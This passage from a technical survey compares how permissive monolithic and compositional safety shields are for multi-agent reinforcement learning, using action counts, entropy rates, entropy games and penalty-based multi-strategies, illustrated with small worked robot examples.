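| Not all may choose 1 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Not all may choose 1 | 10 | 1,023 | 512 | 1 |

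For two agents, "at most one" and "not all" are both the doorway rule. With ten agents they behave very differently, so results for pairs of agents are a poor guide to larger teams. The number of safe joint actions does not predict the loss. With ten agents, the parity rule allows 512 joint actions and "at most one" allows 11, but separate masks preserve fewer under the parity rule because each agent's safe choice depends on what all the others choose.

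### Hidden variables

So far every agent has known the exact state. An agent that observes only part of it has to use the same mask in all states that look alike. If o is an observation, the mask can contain at most

⋂ allowed(s), taken over all states s that fit o.

If several states produce the same observation, the shield has to block an action in all of them when it is unsafe in any one. For example, the water tank's shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If the gauge shows the level only in steps of ten litres, a reading of 90 to 100 covers both 91 litres, where opening is safe, and 95 litres, where it is not. The shield then has to forbid opening the valve at 91 litres too.

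Safe actions blocked because of limited observation count as a loss from splitting the shield only if a component observes less than the monolithic shield. A monolithic shield with the same observations would block the same actions. Suppose robot 2 has the right of way at a doorway, and robot 1 cannot see whether robot 2 is there. A monolithic shield that can see both robots lets robot 1 through whenever robot 2 is absent. Robot 1's own shield never lets it through, because it cannot distinguish an empty doorway from an occupied one.

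The intersection of the states' safe action sets may be empty. If one state requires a car to brake and another that looks the same requires it to speed up, no action is safe in both. The shield must then act earlier to keep the car out of any situation where the two states could be confused, even if the car would actually be in neither.

Designers often merge states to make synthesis feasible. Corsi and colleagues divide a continuous state space into grid cells and compute one set of actions for each cell. Their shields are maximally permissive for the grid but not for the real system. A finer grid narrows this gap but takes more computation. Their navigating robot also cannot see obstacles beyond a certain distance, so its shield treats everything outside the visible square as unsafe. They argue that this is less restrictive than it sounds, since distant obstacles hardly affect which moves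 are safe now. That argument is less convincing for a robot that cannot stop well within its field of view.

Shields with memory can recover some of the missing information. In one of Melcer and colleagues' environments, agents with momentum observe their relative positions but not their speeds, and the shields work out momentum from successive positions.

### Ambiguous shield states

A shield often stores state, such as the time since a valve last moved. A monolithic shield can update this state from the joint action it has just allowed. An agent's separate shield has access to that agent's action and observations, but not to the other agents' actions. Melcer and colleagues call a shield unambiguous if every agent can work out the next shield state from its own action and observations.

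In one example, several agents each control a water valve. Each agent can see the flow through every valve but not whether the other valves are open. An open valve sometimes delivers no water by chance, so an agent that sees no flow through another valve cannot tell whether that valve is open or closed.

Suppose a further rule requires agent 1 to keep its valve closed in the step after agent 2 opens its own. The monolithic shield then needs two states. If valve 2 was closed in the previous step, the shield allows all four joint actions. If valve 2 was open, the shield allows only the two in which agent 1 keeps its valve closed. Both sets are rectangles, so having the agents choose separately would not by itself block anything. But agent 1 cannot tell which state applies when it sees no flow, and when it does see flow, it must keep its valve closed anyway. The separate masks can therefore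 let one agent open its valve at any time only if they keep the other agent's valve always closed. Either way, they permit two joint actions per step, where the monolithic shield often permits four.

In collision avoidance on a grid, by contrast, the agents' relative positions determine the shield state, so it is never ambiguous, but the safe joint actions do not form a rectangle when two agents are close together. Either condition can fail while the other holds. If a monolithic shield meets both in every state, separate masks can reproduce it exactly. Each agent's mask contains all its actions that occur in some safe joint action, any combination of these is safe, and every agent can track the shield state.

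### Priorities and fallbacks

If the safe joint actions do not form a rectangle, some agent has to give way, and the synthesis method determines which. One method starts with a single safe joint action and adds further actions for each agent in turn, keeping only those that are safe in every resulting combination. Melcer and colleagues' decentralisation algorithm works this way and so gives some agent the right of way. At the doorway, if the method starts from (0,0) and considers robot 1 first, robot 1 gets both actions and robot 2 has to wait. If it starts from (0,1) instead, robot 1 cannot add going through, so robot 2 gets the right of way even though the method still considers robot 1 first.

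The joint action that synthesis starts from can also affect how many safe joint actions remain. Suppose two robots carry a table, and each can stand still, walk slowly or walk fast. The table stays up if both stand or both walk, at any speed, and falls if only one walks, so five joint actions are safe. If synthesis starts from "both stand", neither robot can add an action, and both must stand still for as long as the situation lasts. If it starts from "both walk slowly", each robot can add walking fast, which allows four joint actions but rules out stopping. Any rectangle (one set of allowed actions per robot) that contains all five safe joint actions also contains unsafe ones.

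To choose among safe rectangles, Adalat and colleagues prefer the one with the largest sum of mask sizes, then the one with the most joint actions, and break any remaining ties by a fixed order of actions. This rule can choose a rectangle that permits fewer joint actions than another. For example, masks of sizes one and five have a sum of six and permit five joint actions, while masks of sizes two and three have a sum of five and permit six. At the doorway, both rectangles have the same sum and the same number of joint actions, so the order of actions determines which robot may go through. The rule makes the shield reproducible, and any other choice among these rectangles would be just as safe.

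If the robots share a clock, the shield can alternate priority, letting robot 1 go through on even steps and robot 2 on odd steps. The shield still permits only two of the three safe joint actions at each step, but neither robot has to wait forever.

Fallback actions cause a related loss. In ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' state-factored shield, an agent stays where it is if the next component does not admit it. If the agent's current component has to decide about its other agents before the next component's answer arrives, it must keep the agent's cell free in case the agent stays. A second agent then cannot move into the cell as the first one leaves it. A monolithic shield can move a whole line of agents forward in one step because it checks all their moves together, including the front agent's departure.

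In each of these cases, someone has to choose between equally defensible shields, so a largest decentralised shield need not be unique. Melcer and colleagues therefore use a weaker definition, calling a shield maximally permissive if no other shield permits everything it does and more. Both solutions at the doorway meet this definition, as do the 512 shields that each permit a single joint action under the parity rule for ten agents. Even such a shield is difficult to find. Melcer and colleagues note that synthesising decentralised shields directly may be undecidable in some cases, meaning that no algorithm could solve every instance, so they start from a monolithic shield and cut it down.

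Two decentralised shields of the same size can also differ greatly in value. In the doorway example, only one of the two rectangles contains the joint action that earns the team the most reward.

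## Counting permitted actions and permitted histories

Comparing the sets of plays that two shields permit can show which one is stricter, but not by how much. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (2023) describes both this comparison and a numerical one, which penalises a strategy for the moves it blocks. One can also count what a shield permits, either in a single state or along whole histories. Both counts are easy to compute, but they can give very different comparisons of the same two shields.

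A small invented example shows the differences. Two robots share a floor, and each has five moves, so there are 25 joint actions. The model has two states, Far and Near, and each joint action leads to one known state.

- In Far, all 25 joint actions are safe. Twenty keep the robots apart and five bring them close together.
- In Near, the monolithic shield allows 18 joint actions. Twelve of them lead to Far and six to Near.
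- The compositional shield allows the same 25 joint actions in Far. In Near it gives one robot a mask of two moves and the other a mask of four, which leaves eight joint actions. Six of them lead to Far and two to Near.

### Joint actions and individual masks

The simplest measure is the number of joint actions a shield allows in a state. In Near, this number falls by 56%, from 18 of the 25 joint actions (72%) to 8 (32%).

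Adalat and colleagues count for each agent separately. Their cardinality permissiveness of agent i in a shield state x is

ρᵢ(x) = (number of actions in agent i's mask) / (number of actions available to agent i).

In Near, the share is 2/5 = 0.4 for one robot and 4/5 = 0.8 for the other, an average of 0.6. The joint share is the product, 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The gap between the average and the product grows with team size. If each of ten agents keeps 80% of its actions, the average stays at 80%, but the team keeps 0.8¹⁰ of its joint actions, or about 11%.

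A monolithic shield has no individual masks, so individual shares also have no proper counterpart there. If an action counted as permitted for an agent whenever it occurs in some safe joint action, both robots at the doorway would score 100%, even though the shield stops them from going through together. Joint counts avoid this problem and are the better basis for measuring permissiveness loss.

An average over agents can also look harmless when one agent bears the whole loss. In Adalat and colleagues' environment with doors and plates, the two plate holders always score 1 under the ordinary shields. The shields block one of the runner's moves only when it is about to enter a door, but that keeps it from reaching the goal. For this reason, among others, Adalat and colleagues do not optimise cardinality permissiveness. A large mask may also contain many low-value actions and leave out the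 good ones.

The measure's denominator contains only the actions available in the current state, which matters in environments with many obstacles. In one test environment, agents draw paths across a grid and can move only into an empty cell or their own target. An agent surrounded by paths has few moves with or without a shield. If the denominator included all of the agent's actions, the measure would count moves blocked by obstacles as moves blocked by the shield.

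Redundant actions distort the count in the opposite direction. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) computes a monolithic shield for the defender of a small computer network. The defender can do nothing, or monitor, isolate, restore or repair a host. With five hosts, this makes 25 actions, all of which count in every state. When every host is clean, only the five isolating actions change anything. A shield that blocked those five would still allow 80% of the actions, but the defender could no longer affect the network.

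Merging actions with the same effect before counting solves this. The clean network would then have six distinct actions, and the strict shield would permit only one of them. But "the same effect" has to be defined carefully, because two actions that lead to the same state may differ in reward, for example if one uses more energy.

### Averages over states

Summarising a whole shield in one number requires combining the counts from different states. The plain average over Far and Near is (25 + 18)/2 = 21.5 joint actions for the monolithic shield and (25 + 8)/2 = 16.5 for the compositional one, which is 23% lower.

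This figure depends on how the model divides the world into states. If the engineer splits Far into four zones, each with the same 25 joint actions, the averages become 23.6 and 21.6 and the fall shrinks to 8.5%, although the robots can do exactly what they could before. Shields tend to contain many such duplicates because their states include the memory of an automaton. In the water tank from the first section, the same water level appears once for each relevant valve history. Merging states that have identical futures removes exact copies but not the many slightly different positions on a large open floor, which can outweigh in the average the few narrow places where a shield blocks anything.

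Many states in a model never occur in practice, so another choice is to average only over those the agent can reach. Hsain and Almuhammadi do this with a measure they call shield latitude, the average share of the defender's actions that the shield leaves available. When they removed one link from the network, latitude rose from 0.718 to 0.733, although no mask had changed. The average rose because 80 comparatively restricted states had become unreachable. When they added links instead, latitude fell to 0.707, and this time the masks in 56 states had become smaller. Latitude alone therefore can't be used to tell whether the masks changed or only the set of reachable states did. It is also a poor guide to performance. After training against a learning attacker, the defender kept 80.7% of hosts clean in the network with the link removed and 22.7% in the network with added links.

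Averaging over reachable states can rank a stricter shield above a more permissive one. For example, a third shield for the robots could forbid the five joint actions leading from Far to Near. The robots would never reach Near, so the average would cover only Far, where the shield allows 20 of 25 joint actions, or 80%. The compositional shield allows everything this shield allows and more, but its average is 16.5 of 25, or 66%. The ranking is correct if the average covers the states reachable under the monolithic shield and counts a state as zero when the shield being scored allows no actions there. The third shield then scores 40%.

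An average can also weight each state by how often runs visit it. Two robots that pick permitted joint actions at random spend 23% of their time in Near under the monolithic shield and 21% under the compositional one. The average number of permitted joint actions along their runs falls by 8%, from 23.4 to 21.4. Robots whose task keeps them close together would spend more time in Near and lose more permitted actions.

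The size of the winning region does not reflect any loss in this example, because the robots can stay safe from both states under either shield. The region shrinks only if a separate shield has to give up whole states, as with the alley that one robot may not enter because the other might follow.

The size of the winning region also depends on which states are counted. Hsain and Almuhammadi divide the number of winning states by the number of states that do not already violate the specification, which gives 23,730 of 50,000, or 47%, for their reference network. In their model, the attacker may choose to destroy a host at most twice, but the state space includes unreachable states in which the attacker has exceeded this limit. If it is the attacker's turn in such a state, the attacker has no legal move and the defender wins by default. Their definitions give 5⁵ × 2 = 6,250 of these states,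 more than a quarter of the winning region. Counting only the states reachable under a shield does not help, because they are all winning by construction and the fraction would always be 1. A more useful fraction for a compositional shield is the share of the states reachable under the monolithic shield from which the compositional shield still has a safe action for every agent.

### From states to histories

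A history is a sequence of joint actions and the states they lead to. Blocking an action also removes everything that could have followed it, and the number of permitted histories reflects this. The table shows the number of histories that start in Far.

| Steps | Monolithic | Compositional | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| 2 | 590 | 540 | 92% |
| 3 | 13,840 | 11,630 | 84% |
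| 10 | 54 trillion | 25 trillion | 46% |

For two steps under the monolithic shield, 20 first moves lead to Far, where there are 25 continuations, and five lead to Near, where there are 18. That gives 20 × 25 + 5 × 18 = 590. Every further step repeats this calculation, so a matrix of permitted transitions contains all the necessary information. Its rows give the current state, its columns the next state, and its entries the number of permitted joint actions that lead from one to the other:

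monolithic: [[20, 5], [12, 6]]  compositional: [[20, 5], [6, 2]]

In the long run, each step multiplies the number of histories by a fixed factor λ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. For the monolithic shield, λ solves λ² − 26λ + 60 = 0, so λ = 13 + √109 ≈ 23.44. For the compositional shield, λ solves λ² − 22λ + 10 = 0, so λ = 11 + √111 ≈ 21.54, which is 8% lower.

The entropy rate expresses the same growth in bits per step:

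h = lim (1/n) log₂(number of permitted histories of length n) = log₂ λ.

The entropy rate is 4.55 bits per step for the monolithic shield and 4.43 for the compositional one, where a bit is the information in one choice between two equal options. The corresponding quantity in a single state is the base-2 logarithm of the number of permitted actions. In Near, the robots have log₂ 18 ≈ 4.17 bits under the monolithic shield and log₂ 8 = 3 bits under the compositional one. With separate masks, the agents' bits add up to the team's bits.

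Asarin, Cervelle and colleagues (2015) give this definition of entropy for sets of infinite sequences in *Entropy Games and Matrix Multiplication Games*. They had other applications in mind, such as limiting how much information leaks through a hidden channel in a computer system. The figures for shields are derived from their definition but are not in their paper.

The plain average and the growth factor disagree because they weight the states differently. To extend all histories by one step, count the joint actions available at the end of each history and add them up. The growth factor is therefore also an average count, in which the weight of a state is the share of histories that end there:

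- Monolithic: 77.7% of long histories end in Far and 22.3% in Near, and 0.777 × 25 + 0.223 × 18 ≈ 23.44.
- Compositional: 79.6% end in Far and 20.4% in Near, and 0.796 × 25 + 0.204 × 8 ≈ 21.54.

Near has a weight of one half in the plain average but about a fifth among histories, so blocking ten joint actions there removes about two joint actions per step instead of five. If Near were harder to leave, its weight and the loss would both be larger.

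The percentage change in an entropy rate is a misleading measure of how many histories a shield blocks. A fall from 4.55 to 4.43 bits is less than 3%, but the difference of 0.12 bits applies at every step, so over 100 steps the compositional shield permits only about one in 4,400 of the histories that the monolithic shield permits. The difference in bits and the ratio of the growth factors both describe this loss accurately.

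### What the entropy rate leaves out

The entropy rate never ranks a stricter shield above a more permissive one, because if one shield permits only histories that another also permits, its count of histories cannot grow faster. The shield that closes off Near has a growth factor of 20, below the compositional shield's 21.54, so the two are now in the right order. Splitting Far into four zones does not change the growth factors.

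Duplicate states can still cause errors if the same history leads to several of them. Suppose a robot always has two moves, so there are 2ⁿ histories of length n, but the model contains two copies of the robot's only state and each move may lead to either copy. The largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix, [[2, 2], [2, 2]], is 4 instead of 2 because the calculation counts each history many times. Asarin and colleagues' procedure avoids this by first determinising the automaton, which means rebuilding it so that each history leads to exactly one state. If chance or an opponent selects between two states that the agent can tell apart, the branches are different histories and should stay separate.

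A more serious limitation is that the rate reflects only the part of the model where histories multiply fastest. Suppose the robots can take a lift from the upper floor to the lower floor but cannot return. On the upper floor, 20 joint actions keep them there and five take the lift. On the lower floor, they have six joint actions. The matrix is [[20, 5], [0, 6]], and its largest eigenvalue is 20. A shield that forbids the lift also has a growth factor of 20, so the entropy rate is unchanged even though the robots can no longer reach the lower floor. If the monolithic shield lets the system get from every state to every other, blocking any joint action lowers the rate.

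Tasks that end cause a similar problem. If the robot must eventually go through a door, a shield that allows at most 17 waits permits 18 histories, and one that allows at most 170 permits 171. Both shields have an entropy rate of zero, because the number of histories stops growing once the robot has gone through. The total over the whole run distinguishes them, at log₂ 18 ≈ 4.2 bits and log₂ 171 ≈ 7.4 bits.

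Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, work with this total instead of the rate. For a policy that depends only on the current state, it equals

H = Σ L(s) · ξ(s), summed over all states s,

where L(s) is the uncertainty about the next state and ξ(s) is the expected number of visits to s. The total may have no maximum. If the robot waits at the door with probability 0.5 each time, H is 2 bits. With probability 0.9 it is 4.7 bits, and with 0.99 it is 8.1. The total keeps rising as the probability approaches 1, but a robot that always waits is perfectly predictable and has an entropy of zero. For training episodes of fixed length, the simplest remedy is to count the histories of that length.

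### The most random policy under a shield

The entropy of a policy measures how unpredictable the agent's behaviour is. A shield limits this entropy, so the highest entropy a policy can have under a shield is another measure of how much the shield permits. If each joint action leads to one known state, this maximum equals the entropy rate, which is 4.55 bits per step under the monolithic shield and 4.43 under the compositional one.

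In Far, the policy that reaches the maximum favours joint actions that keep the robots apart, because there are fewer ways to continue from Near. Under the monolithic shield, it selects each of these actions with probability 4.3% and each action that brings the robots together with probability 2.9%. Under the compositional shield, the probability of each action that brings them together drops to 1.4%, and the share of time spent in Near falls from 16% to 7%.

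The entropy rate therefore describes the loss for agents that can go elsewhere when a shield restricts their actions in one place. Robots that choose uniformly among the permitted joint actions keep going to Near about as often as before, and their entropy drops from 4.53 to 4.30 bits, twice the drop in the entropy rate. Robots that have to stay in Near lose much more, because at each step they have six ways to remain there under the monolithic shield and two under the compositional one.

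Learning algorithms also use entropy, to keep an agent from settling on one action too early. Adalat and colleagues train many of their agents with variants of PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps and adds a small bonus for the policy's entropy, with a weight of 0.01 in their experiments. This bonus changes as the policy changes during training, whereas a shield's entropy is fixed before training starts. The shield's masks limit the policy's entropy, because an agent with k allowed actions in a state can have at most log₂ k bits there. An agent with one allowed action has zero entropy in that state, whatever the weight of the bonus.

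#### Randomness from the environment

When outcomes are random, the choice of entropy measure matters. Savas and colleagues measure the unpredictability of the sequence of states. *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) does the same, using convex optimisation to find the highest entropy rate of any policy that completes a given task with probability one. Redundant actions add nothing to this measure because they lead to the same states, but randomness in the environment can increase it. A shield could therefore score well by forcing a robot onto an icy patch where it has only one permitted action and slides left or right with equal probability. The sequence of states would gain one bit of entropy per step, although the robot had no choice.

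Causal entropy avoids this. It adds up, over all steps, the uncertainty about the agent's next action given everything the agent has observed so far. *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues, 2021) uses it to design controllers that are deliberately varied. *Control Improvisation* (Fremont, Donzé and colleagues, 2014) introduced the problem of generating random sequences that obey given rules, such as musical improvisations that stay close to a reference melody.

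Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give the example of a regulatory agency that tests a new delivery drone by having a second drone, the test drone, make deliveries in the same area. The test drone's controller has to meet three requirements, whatever the environment does:

- The drones never collide.
- With probability at least 0.8, the test drone visits four houses within ten minutes.
- The causal entropy of the test drone's actions reaches a given threshold.

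Before optimising anything, their algorithm removes all states from which the environment can force a violation of the first requirement. This is the calculation of a winning region for a limited number of steps. If one drops the second requirement and raises the entropy threshold as far as possible, the highest feasible threshold measures how much a shield permits. Doing this once for the monolithic shield and once for the compositional one gives the permissiveness loss in bits. (This use of their method is again a derivation.)

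The maximum can be found by working backwards from the end. Let Vₜ(s) be the highest causal entropy over the remaining t steps from state s, with V₀(s) = 0. Then

Vₜ(s) = log₂ Σ 2^(expected value of Vₜ₋₁ in the next state),

where the sum covers the joint actions that the shield allows in s. Without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of histories. From Far, ten steps give 45.6 bits under the monolithic shield and 44.5 under the compositional one, which matches the 46% in the table.

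Now suppose that, whenever a joint action would leave the robots in Far, a gust pushes them into Near with probability 10%. Over many steps, the recursion gives growth factors of 22.7 and 19.3, so the loss rises from 8% to 15%. The masks are unchanged, but the robots can no longer avoid Near as easily.

The drone example also shows how assumptions about others restrict behaviour. If the agency's model lets the new drone turn round at any time, the test drone has to keep clear of every possible movement, however unlikely. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that this reduces the variety of the tests. A model in which the new drone turns round with a known probability at each house restricts the test drone less. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also allow an interval of probabilities where there is too little data for an exact value. A separate shield that guards against everything a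 teammate might do restricts behaviour in the same way as the first model, and causal entropy can measure this restriction in bits.

### An environment that reduces choice

Shields guard against the worst case, so a natural question is how much choice they guarantee in the worst case. Asarin and colleagues' entropy games fit this question. One player, Despot, tries to keep the number of possible histories small, and another, Tribune, tries to make it large. A third participant, People, picks freely among the options the other two leave open. The payoff is the growth factor of the number of plays.

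In a compositional shield, Despot is the environment, Tribune is the designer who selects one safe rectangle of masks for each state, and People are the learning agents. Asarin and colleagues also allow each transition to have a weight, which is the number of ways to take it. The entries 20 and 5 in the robots' matrix are such weights.

Suppose an adversary controls the wind and, after every step, can use a gust to push the robots from Far into Near. If it always does so, the robots spend all their time in Near, where the growth factor is 18 under the monolithic shield and 8 under the compositional one. The loss is 56%, compared with 8% without wind and 15% with occasional random gusts. Real gusts are not chosen to limit the robots' options, so the adversarial case gives a worst-case guarantee rather than a prediction.

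Asarin and colleagues prove that Despot and Tribune each have an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state. Deciding whether a game's value is below a given number is in the complexity class NP ∩ coNP, so either answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. *The operator approach to entropy games* (2019) later reduced these games to stochastic mean-payoff games, where the players compete over a long-run average payoff.

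When two robots have to give way to each other and several safe rectangles are available, a designer can fix one rectangle for each state or alternate between them. By the theorem about strategies, alternating never gives a higher guaranteed growth factor than the best fixed choice. Alternating means neither robot has to wait forever, but a count of histories does not measure this benefit.

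## Penalties for blocked actions

Counting blocked actions gives each one the same weight, whether it leads out of a burning building or only changes a robot's speed. Penalties can reflect the difference, because the designer assigns a penalty to each action in advance and a shield incurs the penalty for every action it blocks.

*Measuring Permissivity in Finite Games* (Bouyer, Duflot and colleagues, 2009) introduced penalties for blocked actions in games without chance, and Bouyer and colleagues extended them to parity games in 2011. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) extended them to probabilistic systems. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (Thomas Brihaye and Aline Goeminne) studies the trade-off between penalties and the cost of reaching a goal.

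### What a multi-strategy pays

Each edge of the game graph has a weight of zero or more. Whenever it is the controller's turn, a multi-strategy pays the weights of all the edges it blocks at that point. It pays nothing when the environment moves. A play therefore produces a sequence of payments c₀, c₁, c₂, …, and there are three usual ways to combine them:

- The total penalty is c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …
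- The discounted penalty is c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.
- The average penalty is the long-run average payment per step.

The penalty of a multi-strategy is the highest value of any play it permits. A play that violates the requirement has infinite value, so only a winning multi-strategy can have a finite penalty. A multi-strategy with a lower penalty is more permissive.

The three versions of the penalty can rank shields differently. Suppose the robot that may wait in front of a door but must eventually go through receives a penalty of 1 whenever "wait" is blocked. A shield that allows at most 17 waits blocks once, after the 17th wait, and one that allows 170 blocks once, after the 170th. Both have a total penalty of 1 and an average penalty of 0. With γ = 0.99, their discounted penalties are 0.84 and 0.18, so the discounted version favours the longer limit. But each additional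 wait allowed lowers the discounted penalty further, so no shield minimises it.

For reachability, where the controller must reach a target, Bouyer and colleagues' 2009 paper proves that a most permissive strategy exists, that it needs no memory, and that an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. At the door, this strategy blocks waiting immediately. Its total penalty is 1, the same as for the shield that allows 170 waits, so "most permissive" here means only that no other strategy has a lower total penalty.

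### Prices at the doorway

For the two robots at the doorway, suppose a shield receives a penalty of 1 for each safe joint action it blocks and no penalty for blocking the collision (1,1), which every correct shield must block. The penalty for blocking (1,0) could be raised to 10 if, for example, robot 1 carries the more urgent load.

| Joint actions allowed | Every safe joint action costs 1 | (1,0) costs 10 |
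|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0), (1,0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0), (0,1) | 1 | 10 |
| (1,0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0,0) | 2 | 11 |

When the penalties for blocked actions are equal, the two largest rectangles tie. With the higher penalty, giving robot 1 the right of way incurs a tenth of the total penalty of giving it to robot 2. A shield that forces robot 1 through and makes robot 2 wait permits only one joint action, but its total penalty is 2, less than that of the rectangle that lets only robot 2 through. This is because the penalty reflects the value of the remaining actions rather than their number.

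The penalties also determine whether taking turns is worthwhile. If the robots stay at the doorway and alternate the right of way, the average penalty is 1 with equal penalties and 5.5 with the higher penalty. With the higher penalty, the shield with the lowest penalty never lets robot 2 go first.

### From sets of moves to single moves

To find the cheapest multi-strategy, Bouyer and colleagues convert the game into one in which the controller uses an ordinary strategy:

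1. At each position q where it moves, the controller picks a non-empty set F of the available moves. This takes the play to a new position (q, F) and costs the weights of all moves outside F.
2. At (q, F), the opponent picks one of the moves in F, free of charge.

In the new game, the opponent represents both the environment and the learning agent, because the requirement must hold whichever allowed move the agent takes. Every ordinary strategy in the new game corresponds to a multi-strategy in the original game with the same penalty. Long-run average payoff is a standard objective for such games, so existing theory applies.

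The new game may be very large, because a position with k moves has 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty sets of moves, or 33,554,431 for the 25 joint actions of two robots. Bouyer and colleagues therefore build a smaller game that goes through the moves one at a time. The controller allows or blocks each move and incurs a penalty for each one it blocks. If the controller allows a move, the opponent may mark it, replacing any earlier mark. After the last move has been considered, the play follows the marked move. Seeing the moves one by one does not disadvantage the opponent, because it has an optimal strategy that uses a fixed ranking of the moves at each position and takes the highest-ranked one available.

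A similar observation speeds up the algorithm. Suppose it sorts the moves at a position by how well the controller does after each. The opponent will take the allowed move that is worst for the controller, so allowing all the better moves too does no harm and avoids the penalties for blocking them. The algorithm therefore only needs to consider sets made up of one move and every move better than it. With 25 joint actions, there are 25 such sets.

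### Requirements that recur forever

The reduction also works for parity objectives, such as delivering parcels again and again. Bouyer and colleagues use it to prove the result mentioned earlier, that every parity game has a most permissive multi-strategy, which holds for average penalties. Deciding whether some multi-strategy stays within a given penalty is in both NP and coNP, the same bounds as for the entropy games in the previous section. Their algorithm takes time proportional to

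nᵈ⁺³ · m · W,

where n is the number of positions, m the number of moves, W the largest weight and d the number of priorities (the numbers attached to positions). For fixed d and equal weights this is polynomial. Solving the smaller converted game directly can take time proportional to n³ᵈ⁺¹⁰ · W. With two priorities, that is n¹⁶ against at most n⁷, since a game has at most n² moves.

A most permissive multi-strategy may need unlimited memory. In the paper's example, the controller has to leave a position with a loop infinitely often, and blocking the loop incurs a penalty of 2. The controller can block the loop once in every k moves and let k grow over time. The play still leaves infinitely often, while the average penalty falls to 0. A shield with finite memory has to block the loop at least once in every N moves, for some fixed N, so its average penalty stays above 0 if the agent keeps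 choosing the loop.

Average penalties thus get around the problem, described in earlier sections, that such goals have no maximum, but only by ignoring many differences between shields. If one shield lets k grow twice as fast as another, both have an average penalty of 0, and either could be relaxed further without changing that average.

### Penalties when outcomes are uncertain

Dräger and colleagues study games between a controller and an environment, where actions have random outcomes. The requirement is a bound on the probability of reaching certain states or on the expected total reward. A multi-strategy is sound if the requirement holds whichever of its allowed actions the controller chooses and however the environment behaves. All strategies in the paper are memoryless.

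In the paper's example, a robot moves between four locations, and a second robot may obstruct it when it moves east. The first robot has to reach its goal in at most five moves on average, and the fastest strategy takes 3.5. Under this limit, the most permissive multi-strategy lets the robot start in either of two directions and blocks only one action, at one location. If the limit is 16 moves, the most permissive multi-strategy blocks nothing.

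Dräger and colleagues add up penalties in two ways. The static penalty is the sum of the local penalties over all controller states of the model, whether or not a run visits them. The dynamic penalty is the highest expected sum of local penalties along a run, over all choices that the agent and the environment can make.

#### Blocking at random

A deterministic multi-strategy always allows the same set of actions in a given state, while a randomised one draws the set at random. Dräger and colleagues show that randomisation can lower the expected penalty, using a state where one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives none. The expected reward must be at least 0.5, and blocking the unrewarded action carries a penalty of 1. A deterministic multi-strategy has to block that action and incur the full penalty. A randomised one can allow only one action, chosen by a coin toss, which guarantees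 an expected reward of 0.5 with an expected penalty of 0.5.

The task with two shortcuts from the section on maximally permissive strategies gives a similar result. Each shortcut has an accident probability of 0.1, and the overall risk must not exceed 0.1. If blocking a shortcut has a penalty of 1, a deterministic multi-strategy has to block one of them and incurs a penalty of 1. Allowing each shortcut with probability q is safe if (1 − 0.1q)² ≥ 0.9, so q can be at most about 0.513. The static penalty is then 2(1 − q) ≈ 0.974, slightly less than 1.

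Randomisation can also mean that no optimal multi-strategy exists. At the door, a shield can block waiting with a small probability ε at each step. For any ε > 0, the robot goes through with probability one and the static penalty is only ε, but at ε = 0 the robot can wait forever. The static penalty can therefore be arbitrarily close to 0, but no sound multi-strategy reaches 0. Under a dynamic penalty, a robot that waits whenever it can makes 1/ε decisions on average and incurs a penalty of ε at each, so the expected total is 1 for every ε > 0. Dräger and colleagues leave open whether an optimal randomised multi-strategy always exists under dynamic penalties. Among deterministic multi-strategies there is always an optimal one, because a finite model has only finitely many.

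#### Why the problem is hard

A bound on probability or expected reward makes the decisions in different states depend on each other, as with the two shortcuts. Dräger and colleagues prove that finding a low-penalty multi-strategy is NP-hard. This holds for static and dynamic penalties, and for deterministic and randomised multi-strategies.

Their proof encodes the knapsack problem, where one chooses items whose total value is high enough and whose total weight stays within a limit. In the simplest version, a random step leads to one of n states, each representing an item. Blocking the useless action in state i incurs a penalty equal to the item's weight and guarantees success with a probability equal to its value. A multi-strategy that succeeds often enough at a low enough penalty is a solution to the knapsack problem.

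The deterministic problem lies in NP, so a proposed solution is quick to check. For randomised multi-strategies, Dräger and colleagues show only that the problem can be solved with polynomial memory, which may still take exponential time. Improving this bound would be difficult because it would settle an old open problem, the complexity of deciding whether a sum of square roots is below a given number. The shortcut example illustrates why square roots appear, since the best q there is 10(1 − √0.9).

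#### The mixed-integer program

In practice, Dräger and colleagues pass the problem to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which optimise a linear quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. For each controller state s and action a, a variable y(s,a) is 1 if the shield allows the action and 0 if it blocks it. Another variable, x(s), stands for the reward that the shield guarantees from s. If w(s,a) is the price of blocking a and b the required reward, the core of the static version is:

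minimise Σ w(s,a) · (1 − y(s,a)) − x(start), subject to

- x(start) ≥ b
- Σ y(s,a) ≥ 1 for each controller state s, summing over its actions
- x(s) ≤ r(s,a) + expected x of the next state + (1 − y(s,a))

Rewards are scaled so that every x(s) is below 1. If the shield blocks a, the term 1 − y(s,a) is 1 and the last constraint has no effect. If the shield allows a, x(s) can be no higher than the reward that a guarantees. Environment states have the same constraint without the 1 − y(s,a) term, because the controller can't block the environment's moves. Since every non-zero penalty is at least 1, the reward in the objective only breaks ties.

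Loops need extra variables. When a robot waits at a door without earning anything, the constraint is x(door) ≤ x(door), which holds for any value of x(door). The solver could then assign the robot a reward it may never earn. The extra variables ensure that x(s) is positive only if every permitted course of play has some chance of reaching an action that earns a reward.

For dynamic penalties, the program uses more variables to track the expected penalty from each state. Randomised multi-strategies don't fit this form, because the program would have to multiply unknown probabilities by unknown rewards. Dräger and colleagues therefore round all probabilities to multiples of 1/M and add states to the model to represent the random draw. They prove that randomising between two sets of allowed actions in each state is enough, and that a large enough M brings the penalty as close to the optimum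 as desired.

#### Sizes, times and penalties

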